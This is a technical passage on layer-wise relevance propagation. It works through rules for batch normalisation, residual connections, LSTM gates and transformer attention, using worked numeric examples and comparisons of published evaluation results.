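Batch normalisation speeds up training by keeping the activations of each channel in a similar range. During training, it uses the mean and spread of the current batch of images. After training, these are fixed, so the layer only multiplies its input by a constant $s$ and adds a constant $t$. Relevance can pass through the layer unchanged, a propagation rule can treat it as a separate layer, or we can merge it into the neighbouring convolution before applying any rule.

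Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1, inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and weights 1 and −3. Its weighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1. The normalisation multiplies this by −1, and the ReLU passes on the resulting 1.

If the relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged, the contributions are 2 and −3, so the z-plus rule assigns all the relevance to $x_1$. Merging the multiplication into the weights changes the weights to −1 and 3 and the contributions to −2 and 3, so the rule assigns all the relevance to $x_2$.

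| Treatment | Contributions | z-plus: x1, x2 | LRP-0: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed through | 2, −3 | 1, 0 | −2, 3 |
| Merged | −2, 3 | 0, 1 | −2, 3 |

The merged version describes the neuron better, because the neuron computes $-x_1 + 3x_2$ and only $x_2$ raises its activation. LRP-0 gives the same map for both versions, because the −1 cancels between numerator and denominator.

Treating the normalisation as its own layer doesn't solve the problem for z-plus. The layer's single input and its weight are both −1, so the contribution is positive but the weight is negative. A program that sorts contributions by sign passes the relevance on, and $x_1$ again gets everything. If the program sorts weights by sign instead, the relevance is lost because there is no positive weight.

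The added constant $t$ can also cause problems for LRP-0. Suppose the contributions are 3.01 and −3, and the normalisation adds 1 to their sum of 0.01. If the neuron's relevance equals its activation, 1.01, merging assigns 3.01 and −3 to the inputs and 1 to the bias. If the relevance is passed through the normalisation unchanged, LRP-0 divides it by 0.01 and assigns 304.01 and −303 to the inputs. These add up to 1.01, so relevance is conserved, but each message is about a hundred times too large.

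### Canonization

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, study this kind of merging under the name canonization, which means rewriting a network into an equivalent one without the layers that cause difficulties. If the normalisation follows the convolution, the new weights and bias are

$$w' = s\,w, \qquad b' = s\,b + t$$

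If it comes before the convolution, each weight absorbs the multiplier of its own input, and the bias absorbs the constants:

$$w_i' = s_i w_i, \qquad b' = b + \sum_i w_i t_i$$

This second formula fails at the edge of the image if the convolution pads its input with zeros. The padding doesn't contain the added constants, so the correct bias at the edge differs from the bias in the middle, but a standard convolution has only one bias per channel.

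DenseNet, a classifier in which each layer feeds many later ones, is harder to rewrite because a ReLU separates each normalisation from the convolution after it. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU, and replace the ReLU with a new activation function. The normalisation $sx + t$ is zero when its input $x$ equals $\theta = -t/s$. The new function passes its input on if the normalisation would make it positive and outputs $\theta$ otherwise. (When $s$ is negative, the published formula compares the input with $-\theta$, but it should use $\theta$.) The normalisation now comes directly before the convolution and can merge with it.

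The swap preserves the network's function but can change the relevance. Suppose a normalisation subtracts 3 and its input is 2. The ReLU outputs zero, so the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer. After the swap it outputs 3, and with a weight of 1 it contributes 3, which a merged bias of −3 cancels. Under LRP-0, the neuron now receives relevance and the bias receives the opposite amount. Canonization therefore removes one way in which relevance depends on how the network is written, but it can introduce another.

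In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) compared merging with bypassing on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, judging the maps by eye. They preferred merging for convolutional networks. For dense networks with batch normalisation, both methods produced unusable maps that highlighted the whole centre of the image, although the networks classified more than 97% of digits correctly.

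Pahde and colleagues measured the effect on images from 50 ImageNet classes. In these results, the deletion score is higher if blurring the top-ranked regions lowers the class score more, and the last column gives the share of relevance inside the object's box:

| Network | Method | Deletion score, before and after | Share in box, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Excitation backprop | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.68, 0.70 |
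| VGG-16 | Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.65, 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | Excitation backprop | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.66, 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Excitation backprop | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | Excitation backprop | 0.15, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.68, 0.81 |

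Canonization helped DenseNet most, despite the silent neurons. On EfficientNet, it moved relevance outside the bounding box for both methods. Pahde and colleagues attribute the poor results there to the alpha-beta setting, but that can't explain why excitation backprop also became worse at locating the object. Canonization also didn't make excitation backprop more sensitive to the class. On VGG-16, the similarity between its maps for the correct class and a random class was 1.00 before and after.

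Merging works only because the constants are fixed after training. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, computes its mean and spread anew for every input.

### Skip connections

A residual network (ResNet) consists of blocks that compute $y = x + F(x)$. A skip connection carries $x$ around the few convolutions that make up the branch $F$, and an addition joins the two paths. If the block changes the size of its input, the skip connection also contains a small convolution. In the backward pass, the relevance of the block's input is the sum of the relevance arriving along both paths, which *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes as the standard procedure. A rule is still needed for dividing the relevance between the two paths at the addition.

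An addition is a weighted sum whose weights are all 1, so the ordinary rules apply. They work badly when the two paths nearly cancel. In a ResNet, the skip connection usually carries the output of a ReLU, which can't be negative, but the branch can output negative values. Near-cancellation therefore occurs whenever a branch almost erases a feature. Suppose the skip connection carries 3, the branch outputs −2.9, and their sum has a relevance of 1:

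| Rule at the addition | Skip connection | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30 | −29 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 |
| In proportion to absolute values | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything to the branch | 0 | 1 |

Splitting relevance between the skip connection and the branch in proportion to the absolute values of their outputs keeps the shares small, but it credits the branch for a feature that it nearly erased. An equal split ignores the values. Sending all the relevance into the branch gives the skip connection none, even when the branch outputs zero.

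Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (*REACH*, 2026) encountered this problem in a network that estimates radio channels between vehicles. They note that the sum can vanish because the paths cancel or because a fading signal weakens both, and that the epsilon rule's result then depends mostly on epsilon. They chose gradient times input, which copies the gradient to both paths without dividing. Using LRP-0 in every layer would also keep the messages moderate, as it does at any ReLU neuron whose contributions nearly cancel.

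### A proposal for ResNet and its successors

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* recommends splitting relevance at every skip connection in proportion to the absolute values of the branches. It uses z-plus for the convolutions, dense layers and pooling, and passes relevance unchanged through batch normalisation. Finally, heat quantization rounds the map to eight levels to even out relevance concentrated in irrelevant regions.

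The researchers tested it with a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They set pixels to zero in the order of the map, then started from an empty image and inserted pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability, in percent, and the main result is insertion minus deletion:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 |
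| LRP, epsilon rule | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 11.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Score-CAM | 48.8 | 13.3 | 35.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| Proposed method | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |

The proposed method also outperformed Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which are both related to the class activation map, on a collection of bird photographs. Its difference was 58.2, compared with 45.7 for Score-CAM.

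Much of the gain seems to come from the rounding (heat quantization). In a version that sent no relevance through the unmodified skip connections, it raised the difference from 37.6, about level with Grad-CAM, to 51.0. How relevance was divided mattered much less. With quantization, splitting it equally at every skip connection scored 51.7, compared with 54.5 for splitting it by absolute values. Rounding also changes the sum of the map, so the final map does not conserve the score exactly, even though the relevance that reached the pixels did.

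The LRP baseline is weak evidence against older versions of LRP because the researchers report no baseline with merged batch normalisation. They also tried a mixture of the epsilon and z-plus rules for the baseline, which again scored 1.1. Their own method reached 64.4 with the same mixture.

They counted a map as a failure if its difference was no higher than Grad-CAM's average, and 31.1% of their maps failed. Among the 100 worst, 40 marked too small an area, 35 the wrong area and 25 too large an area. Dividing by absolute values also left grid patterns, which they did not explain. A likely cause is the small convolution in some skip connections, which uses only every second row and column and so passes relevance back to only a quarter of the positions.

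Nyiri and Gibaru attribute similar artefacts in ResNet maps to such upsampling. Their method rescales the relevance on each path so that its total is the same at the start and end of the block, then adds the relevance from the two paths. They acknowledge that this rescaling can divide by a small number, which the method avoids everywhere else.

Researchers still divide relevance at skip connections in different ways. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the epsilon rule to the addition. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) gives each path half the relevance and calls this LRP-0, although LRP-0 would split the relevance equally only if both paths carried the same value.

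Newer convolutional networks are also difficult because their hidden values can be negative even outside the branches. Gibaru and Nyiri found that on one such network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, z-plus lost part of the output and LRP-0 no longer matched gradient times input. They conserved the output with a version of the alpha-beta rule in which the two weights can differ from neuron to neuron.

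## Gates, attention and other layers that multiply signals

The rules so far divide a sum among its terms. LSTMs (recurrent networks with memory cells) and transformers also multiply signals by one another, and a product has no separate terms. If a unit multiplies 2 by 3, neither factor accounts for a particular part of the 6, because the result would be zero if either factor were zero.

Gradient times input assigns the whole product to each factor. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so $a$ receives $ab$, as does $b$. For 2 × 3, each factor receives 6, so the shares add up to 12, twice the output. This happens because doubling both factors quadruples the product, whereas doubling the inputs of a ReLU network without biases only doubles its output. The error grows when products follow one another. A network that squares its input three times in a row computes $x^8$, and gradient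 times input assigns $x$ eight times the output.

These are the main options for a gate of 2 and a signal of 3:

| Rule | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Even split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| In proportion to the values | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Everything to the signal | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The even split agrees with the Shapley values for a baseline of zero, since changing the first factor from zero to its actual value adds nothing and then changing the second adds 6. Splitting in proportion to the values is harder to justify, because multiplying the gate by 10 and dividing the signal by 10 leaves the product unchanged but makes the shares 5.9 and 0.1. Giving all the relevance to the signal makes sense only if the two factors have different roles, as they do in an LSTM.

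### Gates in an LSTM

At each step of a sequence, an LSTM's memory cell multiplies its old content by a forget gate and adds a new signal multiplied by an input gate:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, z_t$$

An output gate then multiplies the cell's output. Each gate is the sigmoid of a weighted sum, so it lies between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The signal $z_t$ is usually the hyperbolic tangent of another weighted sum.

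Arras and colleagues recommend the signal-take-all rule, which gives the gate no relevance, because they argue that gates control the flow of information and are not meant to be information themselves. They also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product can be zero only where the signal is zero. The product's derivative with respect to the gate's weighted sum has the signal as a factor, so the gate's term in the Taylor expansion is zero at any such root. This derivation is less arbitrary than those for dense layers, where different roots led to different rules.

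The derivation is not exact, however, when the activation function is the hyperbolic tangent. If the signal's weighted sum is 2, its activation is 0.96, but the Taylor term uses the slope at the root, which is 1, and gives 2. The rule does not correct for this mismatch and passes on exactly the relevance that the product received. With a ReLU or no activation function, there would be no mismatch.

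The memory cell is a sum, so LRP-0 divides its relevance among the terms in proportion to their values. A signal from an earlier step therefore gets relevance in proportion to its original size multiplied by all the forget gates since then. If every forget gate is 0.9, a signal from 20 steps ago keeps 12% of its original size. This correctly describes how much of the signal is left in the cell, but early words get little relevance unless the forget gates stay close to 1.

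### Tests on sentiment and arithmetic

Arras and colleagues compared signal-take-all with splitting relevance evenly, in proportion to the two weighted sums, or in proportion to their absolute values. Their first test used an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and removed up to five words from each. When they removed the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences, accuracy fell about as fast with signal-take-all as with occlusion, and faster than with gradient times input. The other three product rules did little better than removing words at random.

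For their second test, they trained LSTMs with a single memory cell and only 17 parameters to add two numbers from a longer sequence. The position of a number in its input vector marked it as one of the two to be added. A correct map should give relevance only to these two numbers and in proportion to their values. Arras and colleagues measured both properties on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 numbers and averaged the results over 50 networks:

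| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Even split | 29% | 51% | 54% |
| In proportion to the sums | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| In proportion to absolute values | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Occlusion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The proportional splits hardly did better than spreading relevance evenly over the whole sequence, which would put about 15% on the two numbers. For subtraction, signal-take-all and gradient times input still gave correlations close to 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. Occlusion's correlation for the second number was only −0.69, and it put only 25% of its relevance on the two numbers. Setting a number to zero also removes its mark, which may make the network treat one number as the other.

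The success of gradient times input shows that this test can't detect a method that counts products twice, since correlations and shares stay the same when every relevance doubles. Arras and colleagues also report that signal-take-all did worse on these tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that these larger networks use their gates to store the numbers, which would contradict the argument for the rule.

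A clear case of this comes from a game in which an agent moves along a row of squares and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The agent gets its whole reward at the end. A simplified LSTM learned to predict the reward by remembering the moneybag and using that memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, although no coin would have counted without it. The even split and the proportional split both gave relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to it, but a little relevance remained in the memory cell.

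The best rule therefore depends on what a network has learned to store in its gates, which can't be determined from the architecture alone. The same question arises for state-space models such as Mamba, because they multiply a running state by factors computed from the input.

### Attention and normalisation in a transformer

A transformer represents each token by a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an attention head, each token has a query, a key and a value, all computed from its vector with learned weights. The product of one token's query and another's key gives a score $x_i$, and the softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $s_i$ that add up to one. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by attention:

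$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_i s_i v_i$$

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 8, they contribute 3 and 2, and the output is 5. We'll assume the output's relevance is also 5.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where gradient times input stops conserving relevance in such a network. For a single output like this one, the error in an attention head is twice the attention-weighted covariance between scores and values. In the example, the covariance is −0.82. Gradient times input assigns 3 and 2 to the values, but also −0.82 each to the queries and the keys, so the total is 3.35.

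The error is worse in layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Ali and colleagues show that the relevance below this layer adds up to

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]} \sum_j R(y_j)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the total gets through. The reason is that doubling all the activations also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same, and the shares must cancel.

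RMSNorm, a simpler version that divides by the root mean square, is an example. For activations of 3 and 4, the root mean square is 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54, or 0.85. Gradient times input assigns the two activations shares of 0.54 and −0.54 of this output. The negative share makes sense because a larger second activation reduces the first output, as a larger neighbour does in local response normalisation. But the shares sum to zero instead of 0.85.

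### Treating attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants. The head then computes an ordinary weighted sum of the values, so LRP-0 assigns 3 and 2 to the values and nothing to the scores. In the RMSNorm example, the first activation gets 0.85 and the second gets 0. The change takes only a few words of code. The program detaches these quantities, meaning it ignores their dependence on the input when computing the gradient, and then runs gradient times input as usual.

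The researchers compared the sum of each map with the model's output for a sentiment classifier and for a transformer that recognizes digits represented as graphs of image patches. With their rules, the sum was close to the output, and they attribute the remaining differences to biases. With gradient times input on the digits, the sum and the output were almost anticorrelated.

They also tested the changes separately. They started from a sentence of placeholder tokens, inserted the real tokens in order of relevance, and recorded the probability of the correct class. For molecules, they added atoms to an empty graph instead. A larger area under the curve is better:

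| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Constant LayerNorm divisor | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement came from LayerNorm. Holding the attention weights constant had a small effect and slightly lowered two of the four scores when it was the only change.

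Ali and colleagues looked at the relevance of names in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction towards positive, and "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards negative.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of their method had no relevance rule for the activation functions in the MLP blocks, the dense layers between attention layers, and used the ordinary gradient there. These functions are usually smooth, so their slope differs from the ratio of output to input. The SiLU function, for example, multiplies its input by the input's own sigmoid. At an input of 1, it outputs 0.73, but its slope is 0.93, so gradient times input passes on 127% of the relevance.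 The identity rule fixes this by passing relevance through an activation function unchanged.

### AttnLRP's rules for attention

When attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys get no relevance, so a map can show which values a head used but not why it attended to those tokens. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds rules that let relevance pass through the attention weights as well.

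The first of these applies to the product of attention weights and values. The output is a sum of products, so AttnLRP divides its relevance in proportion to the products and then splits each part evenly between its two factors. For attention weight $i$ and one output $o$, this gives

$$R(s_i) = \frac{s_i v_i}{2\,o}\, R(o)$$

and the value $v_i$ gets the same amount. In the example, the products are 3 and 2, so the attention weights get 1.5 and 1, and the values also get 1.5 and 1. All 5 units of relevance are still there. The epsilon rule without the factor of 2 would have passed on 10.

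The relevance of the attention weights then goes through the softmax. The derivative of weight $s_j$ with respect to score $x_i$ is $s_j(\delta_{ij} - s_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. AttnLRP expands the softmax around the actual scores, so the term for $x_i$ is this derivative times $x_i$. As a fraction of the output $s_j$, it determines the message:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\, s_j(\delta_{ij} - s_i)}{s_j}\, R(s_j) = x_i(\delta_{ij} - s_i)\, R(s_j)$$

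Adding up the messages from all the attention weights gives

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

The first score gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second gets 0. The negative sign is correct because more attention to the first token would move the average towards 4 and lower the output.

| Rule | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
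| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | 0 | 4.18 |
| Constant attention weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |

AttnLRP loses more than half of the relevance here. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 2.91 to a hidden bias. The softmax outputs equal attention weights even when all the scores are zero, just as a neuron with a bias has an output when its inputs are zero. They count this relevance as preserved, as they do for other biases, although it never reaches a token.

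This loss of relevance can be hard to justify in particular cases. If both tokens had a value of 5, the output would be 5 however the head distributed its attention, so the values alone would determine it. AttnLRP correctly gives both scores zero relevance, but the bias still takes half of the head's relevance. The relevance of each score also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevances from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38.

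Rules that force the softmax to conserve relevance are less stable. One such rule passes each attention weight's relevance straight to its score. In the example, the second score, which is 0, would receive 1 unit, and the next step would divide by 0. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* instead spreads the bias evenly over the scores, which can cause the same problem. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both rules on a question about a 1922 Everest expedition, relevance values reached $10^{15}$, whereas with AttnLRP or constant attention weights they stayed between −4 and 4.

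This may also help explain why the even split did so badly in the LSTM tests. A gate can likewise receive relevance while its weighted sum is close to zero, which leads to huge messages. Arras and colleagues used no stabilising constant in the arithmetic tests, so their results may be due as much to the treatment of the sigmoid as to the even split.

### Normalisation and gated MLPs

AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division in LayerNorm and RMSNorm, which has the same effect as treating the divisor as constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. There, the divisor is $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and its slope is zero, so each output depends only on the corresponding input.

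But the expansion approximates the actual output very poorly. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the divisor at zero is 0.001, so the expansion gives 3,000 for an output that is really 0.85. The derivation ignores this discrepancy and uses the expansion only to determine which input gets the relevance. The improved maps in Ali and colleagues' tests are better evidence for the rule.

Many recent language models also have gated MLPs, which compute two weighted sums of the same input, pass one (the gate) through an activation function such as SiLU, and multiply the result by the other (the signal). If the gate is 1 and the signal is 2, the SiLU turns the 1 into 0.73 and the product is 1.46. AttnLRP gives half of the product, 0.73, to each path, and the identity rule passes the gate's share back through the SiLU unchanged. Gradient times input would give 1.46 to the signal and 1.86 to the gate, a total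 of 2.3 times the product.

In mixture-of-experts models, a small routing network scores several MLPs, called experts, and multiplies their outputs by weights from a softmax. The rules for softmax and products apply here too.

### One modified backward pass

None of this requires a separate program for each rule. As with LRP-0 in a ReLU network, relevance divided by activation behaves like a gradient. The program carries this ratio backwards, changes the ordinary gradient in a few places and multiplies by the input at the end:

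| Operation | Change to the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None |
| Softmax | None |
| Activation function | Use output divided by input instead of the slope |
| Product of two signals | Halve the gradient of each |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Treat the divisor as a constant |

These changes reproduce the rules exactly if epsilon is zero. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, also implements the formulas explicitly, but this version is slow according to its documentation. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the graph of elementary operations that a deep-learning library records.

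If the program recomputes some activations to save memory, AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per explanation, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Removing one token at a time needs a forward pass for each token, or 1,000 passes for a 1,000-token prompt, but hardly any extra memory. Each AttnLRP pass explains only one logit, so explaining a whole answer takes one pass per token in the answer.

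### How AttnLRP was evaluated

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches from an input in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. If a map is good, the output drops quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they scored each method by the area between the two curves. On a question-answering dataset, they also checked how often the most relevant token belonged to the correct answer in the text.

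| Method | Images (ViT-B-16) | Film reviews (Llama 2) | Wikipedia (Llama 2) | Answers (Mixtral) | Answers (Flan-T5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
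| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and the version compared with AttnLRP also weights them by their gradients. AttnLRP had the highest score in every column, tying with rollout on Flan-T5.

On images, nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage over the older method came from the gamma rule. With attention weights held constant, using this rule in the dense layers raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. Passing relevance through the attention weights as well added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues say that gamma needs careful tuning for image transformers. They did not use it for language models, whose maps had no visible noise.

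The two approaches differed most on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, where AttnLRP found the answer 46 percentage points more often. On Flan-T5, the gap was 3 points. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's routing and gated MLPs, so the rules for these parts may matter more than the rule for attention. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, was better than AttnLRP at marking the whole answer in Mixtral. Its overlap with the correct text was 0.83, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP.

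The result of a removal test depends on how we remove the token. In the head with two tokens, setting the first value to zero without changing the attention weights lowers the output from 5 to 2, which matches the relevance of 3 under constant attention weights. But if we delete the first token from the sequence, the second gets all the attention and the output rises to 8, so by that measure the first token was lowering the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about the gap between LRP and this kind of deletion.

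AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden neurons. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", the method identified a relevant neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another linked to sweets, and the model then wrote about a candy store. This shows that the sweets neuron can steer the model, but it doesn't establish that the cold neuron mattered for "Arctic", because such strong amplification might have had the same effect either way.

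### Later extensions and uses

Transformers also need information about word order, because attention alone can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls relevance for positions the missing ingredient in explanations of transformers. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector, and Ali and colleagues assigned relevance to the sum, so their maps don't separate a word's relevance from that of its position. Other models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. A rule that treats this rotation as a fixed set of weights repeats the moneybag problem by giving the position no relevance, however much the prediction depends on word order.

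Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make the split between paths adjustable. Their weights for the query, key and value paths add up to one, as do their weights for the two paths of a gated MLP. They adopt AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax, which they describe as stable but not conservative. AttnLRP's own split corresponds to weights of ½ for the value and ¼ each for the query and key, and treating the attention weights as constant gives the value a weight of 1.

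One test of the maps on Llama 3.1 compared a run without the most important tokens to a run with only those tokens. The score was the probability of the correct next word in the second run minus its probability in the first. On questions about a text, the method scored 74.8, and averaging the attention weights scored 72.4. On film reviews, the method scored 30.2, and the best alternative scored 11.9. The comparison left out AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether adjustable weights are better than even splits.

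Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast simulated time series and used AttnLRP relevance to infer which variables cause which. Their method recovered the known causal graph about as well as or better than established algorithms. But a wrong link could come from a poorly trained forecaster as well as from a propagation rule. Their theorem also concerns squared derivatives, which they approximate with the average absolute relevance, so the test doesn't check the sign of the relevance or whether its sum is correct.

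To find out which neurons matter for a language, Le and Li masked the neurons they had selected for it and, as a control, an equal number of random ones. Masking the neurons selected for Vietnamese hurt performance on Vietnamese far more than masking random ones. For Chinese, masking the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 33.1%, while masking random ones lowered it to 31.7%. On their score for language-specific damage, the selected Chinese neurons got 0.08 and the random ones 0.15, although Le and Li claim a consistent advantage over random masking.

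The failure on Chinese may have a cause other than AttnLRP. Le and Li selected neurons by kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, because they expected a neuron's relevance to be more concentrated for its own language. Kurtosis stays the same when all of a neuron's relevance values double or change sign. So the experiment couldn't detect a rule that counts products twice, and successful selection wouldn't confirm that the amounts of relevance are right.

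Allouche and Keshet use relevance as a training signal while the model is answering. At each new token, they adjust the keys and values to raise the relevance of the image or audio tokens, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much, and then discard the adjustment. This requires differentiating the relevance calculation. With LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't there fell from 52% to 43%. The share of objects present that the captions mentioned also fell, from 75% to 72%. Relevance can therefore steer a model towards its image, but a propagation rule could be useful for steering even if it divides the logit incorrectly. Relevance patching, which uses LRP to estimate the effect of replacing a hidden activation, allows a more direct check because researchers can also make the replacement and measure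 its effect.

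## How implementation choices change the map

Anyone who computes a relevance map has to choose a rule for each layer, the size of its parameters and a value to start from. They also have to decide what happens to biases, where to stop and how to turn the numbers into colours. Software often makes some of these choices by default. In the small network, every one of them changes the result:

| Decision | Options | Result for x1, x2 |
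|---|---|---|
| Rule for the hidden neurons, with LRP-0 at the output | LRP-0; gamma 0.25; z-plus | −4, 8; −1, 5; 2, 2 |
| Size of epsilon, in both layers | 0; 1 | −4, 8; −0.8, 3.6 |
| Starting value | logit of 4; fixed value of 1 | −4, 8; −1, 2 |
| A bias of 1 on h1 | absorbs relevance; left out of the denominator; spread equally | −4, 8; −2.67, 8.67; −3, 9 |
| Stopping layer | inputs; hidden layer | −4, 8; 6, −2 for h1 and h2 |
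| Display | signed; absolute values | −4, 8; 4, 8 |

### Different rules for different layers

Most recent work on image classifiers uses a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. A typical composite applies LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the dense layers near the output, the gamma or z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, and the box, w-squared or flat rule at the input pixels.

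Near the output, the main concern is keeping the classes apart. Two classes share all the layers below and differ only in their output weights, so a rule that ignores negative weights discards much of the difference. Further down, the noise that LRP-0 inherits from the gradient is the bigger problem. Samek and colleagues show that under the gamma rule, relevance divided by activation follows a smoothed version of the chain rule. They compare this to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, whereas LRP needs only one backward pass. A pixel value of zero usually has no special meaning, so pixel value times weight is a poor measure of a pixel's share of the relevance.

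The order of the rules matters:

| Output layer | Hidden neurons | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | −4 | +8 |
| LRP-0 | z-plus | +2 | +2 |
| z-plus | LRP-0 | +2.67 | +1.33 |
| z-plus | z-plus | +2.67 | +1.33 |

LRP-0 at the output layer gives $h_2$ a relevance of −2, so $h_2$ still affects the map, but z-plus gives it zero relevance, and no rule in the lower layers can restore its contribution.

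A simpler option is to use z-plus in every hidden layer, which, as Arras and colleagues note, leaves no parameter to set. Excitation backprop does this, so the experiments by Pahde and colleagues allow a comparison with a composite. Their composite, called EpsilonPlus, uses the epsilon rule in dense layers and z-plus in convolutions. These are the results after they merged batch normalisation into the convolutions:

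| Network | Similarity to the map for a random class: z-plus throughout, composite | Share of relevance in the object's box: z-plus throughout, composite |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.00, 0.54 | 0.70, 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.97, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.00, 0.65 | 0.72, 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.89, 0.48 | 0.73, 0.77 |

The composite made the maps much more specific to the class on all four networks, and it also did slightly better on the deletion test. However, its maps changed somewhat more under small disturbances of the image on every network except EfficientNet. The similarity scores need careful interpretation because, as Pahde and colleagues point out, maps concentrated on the one object in a picture will resemble each other whatever class they explain.

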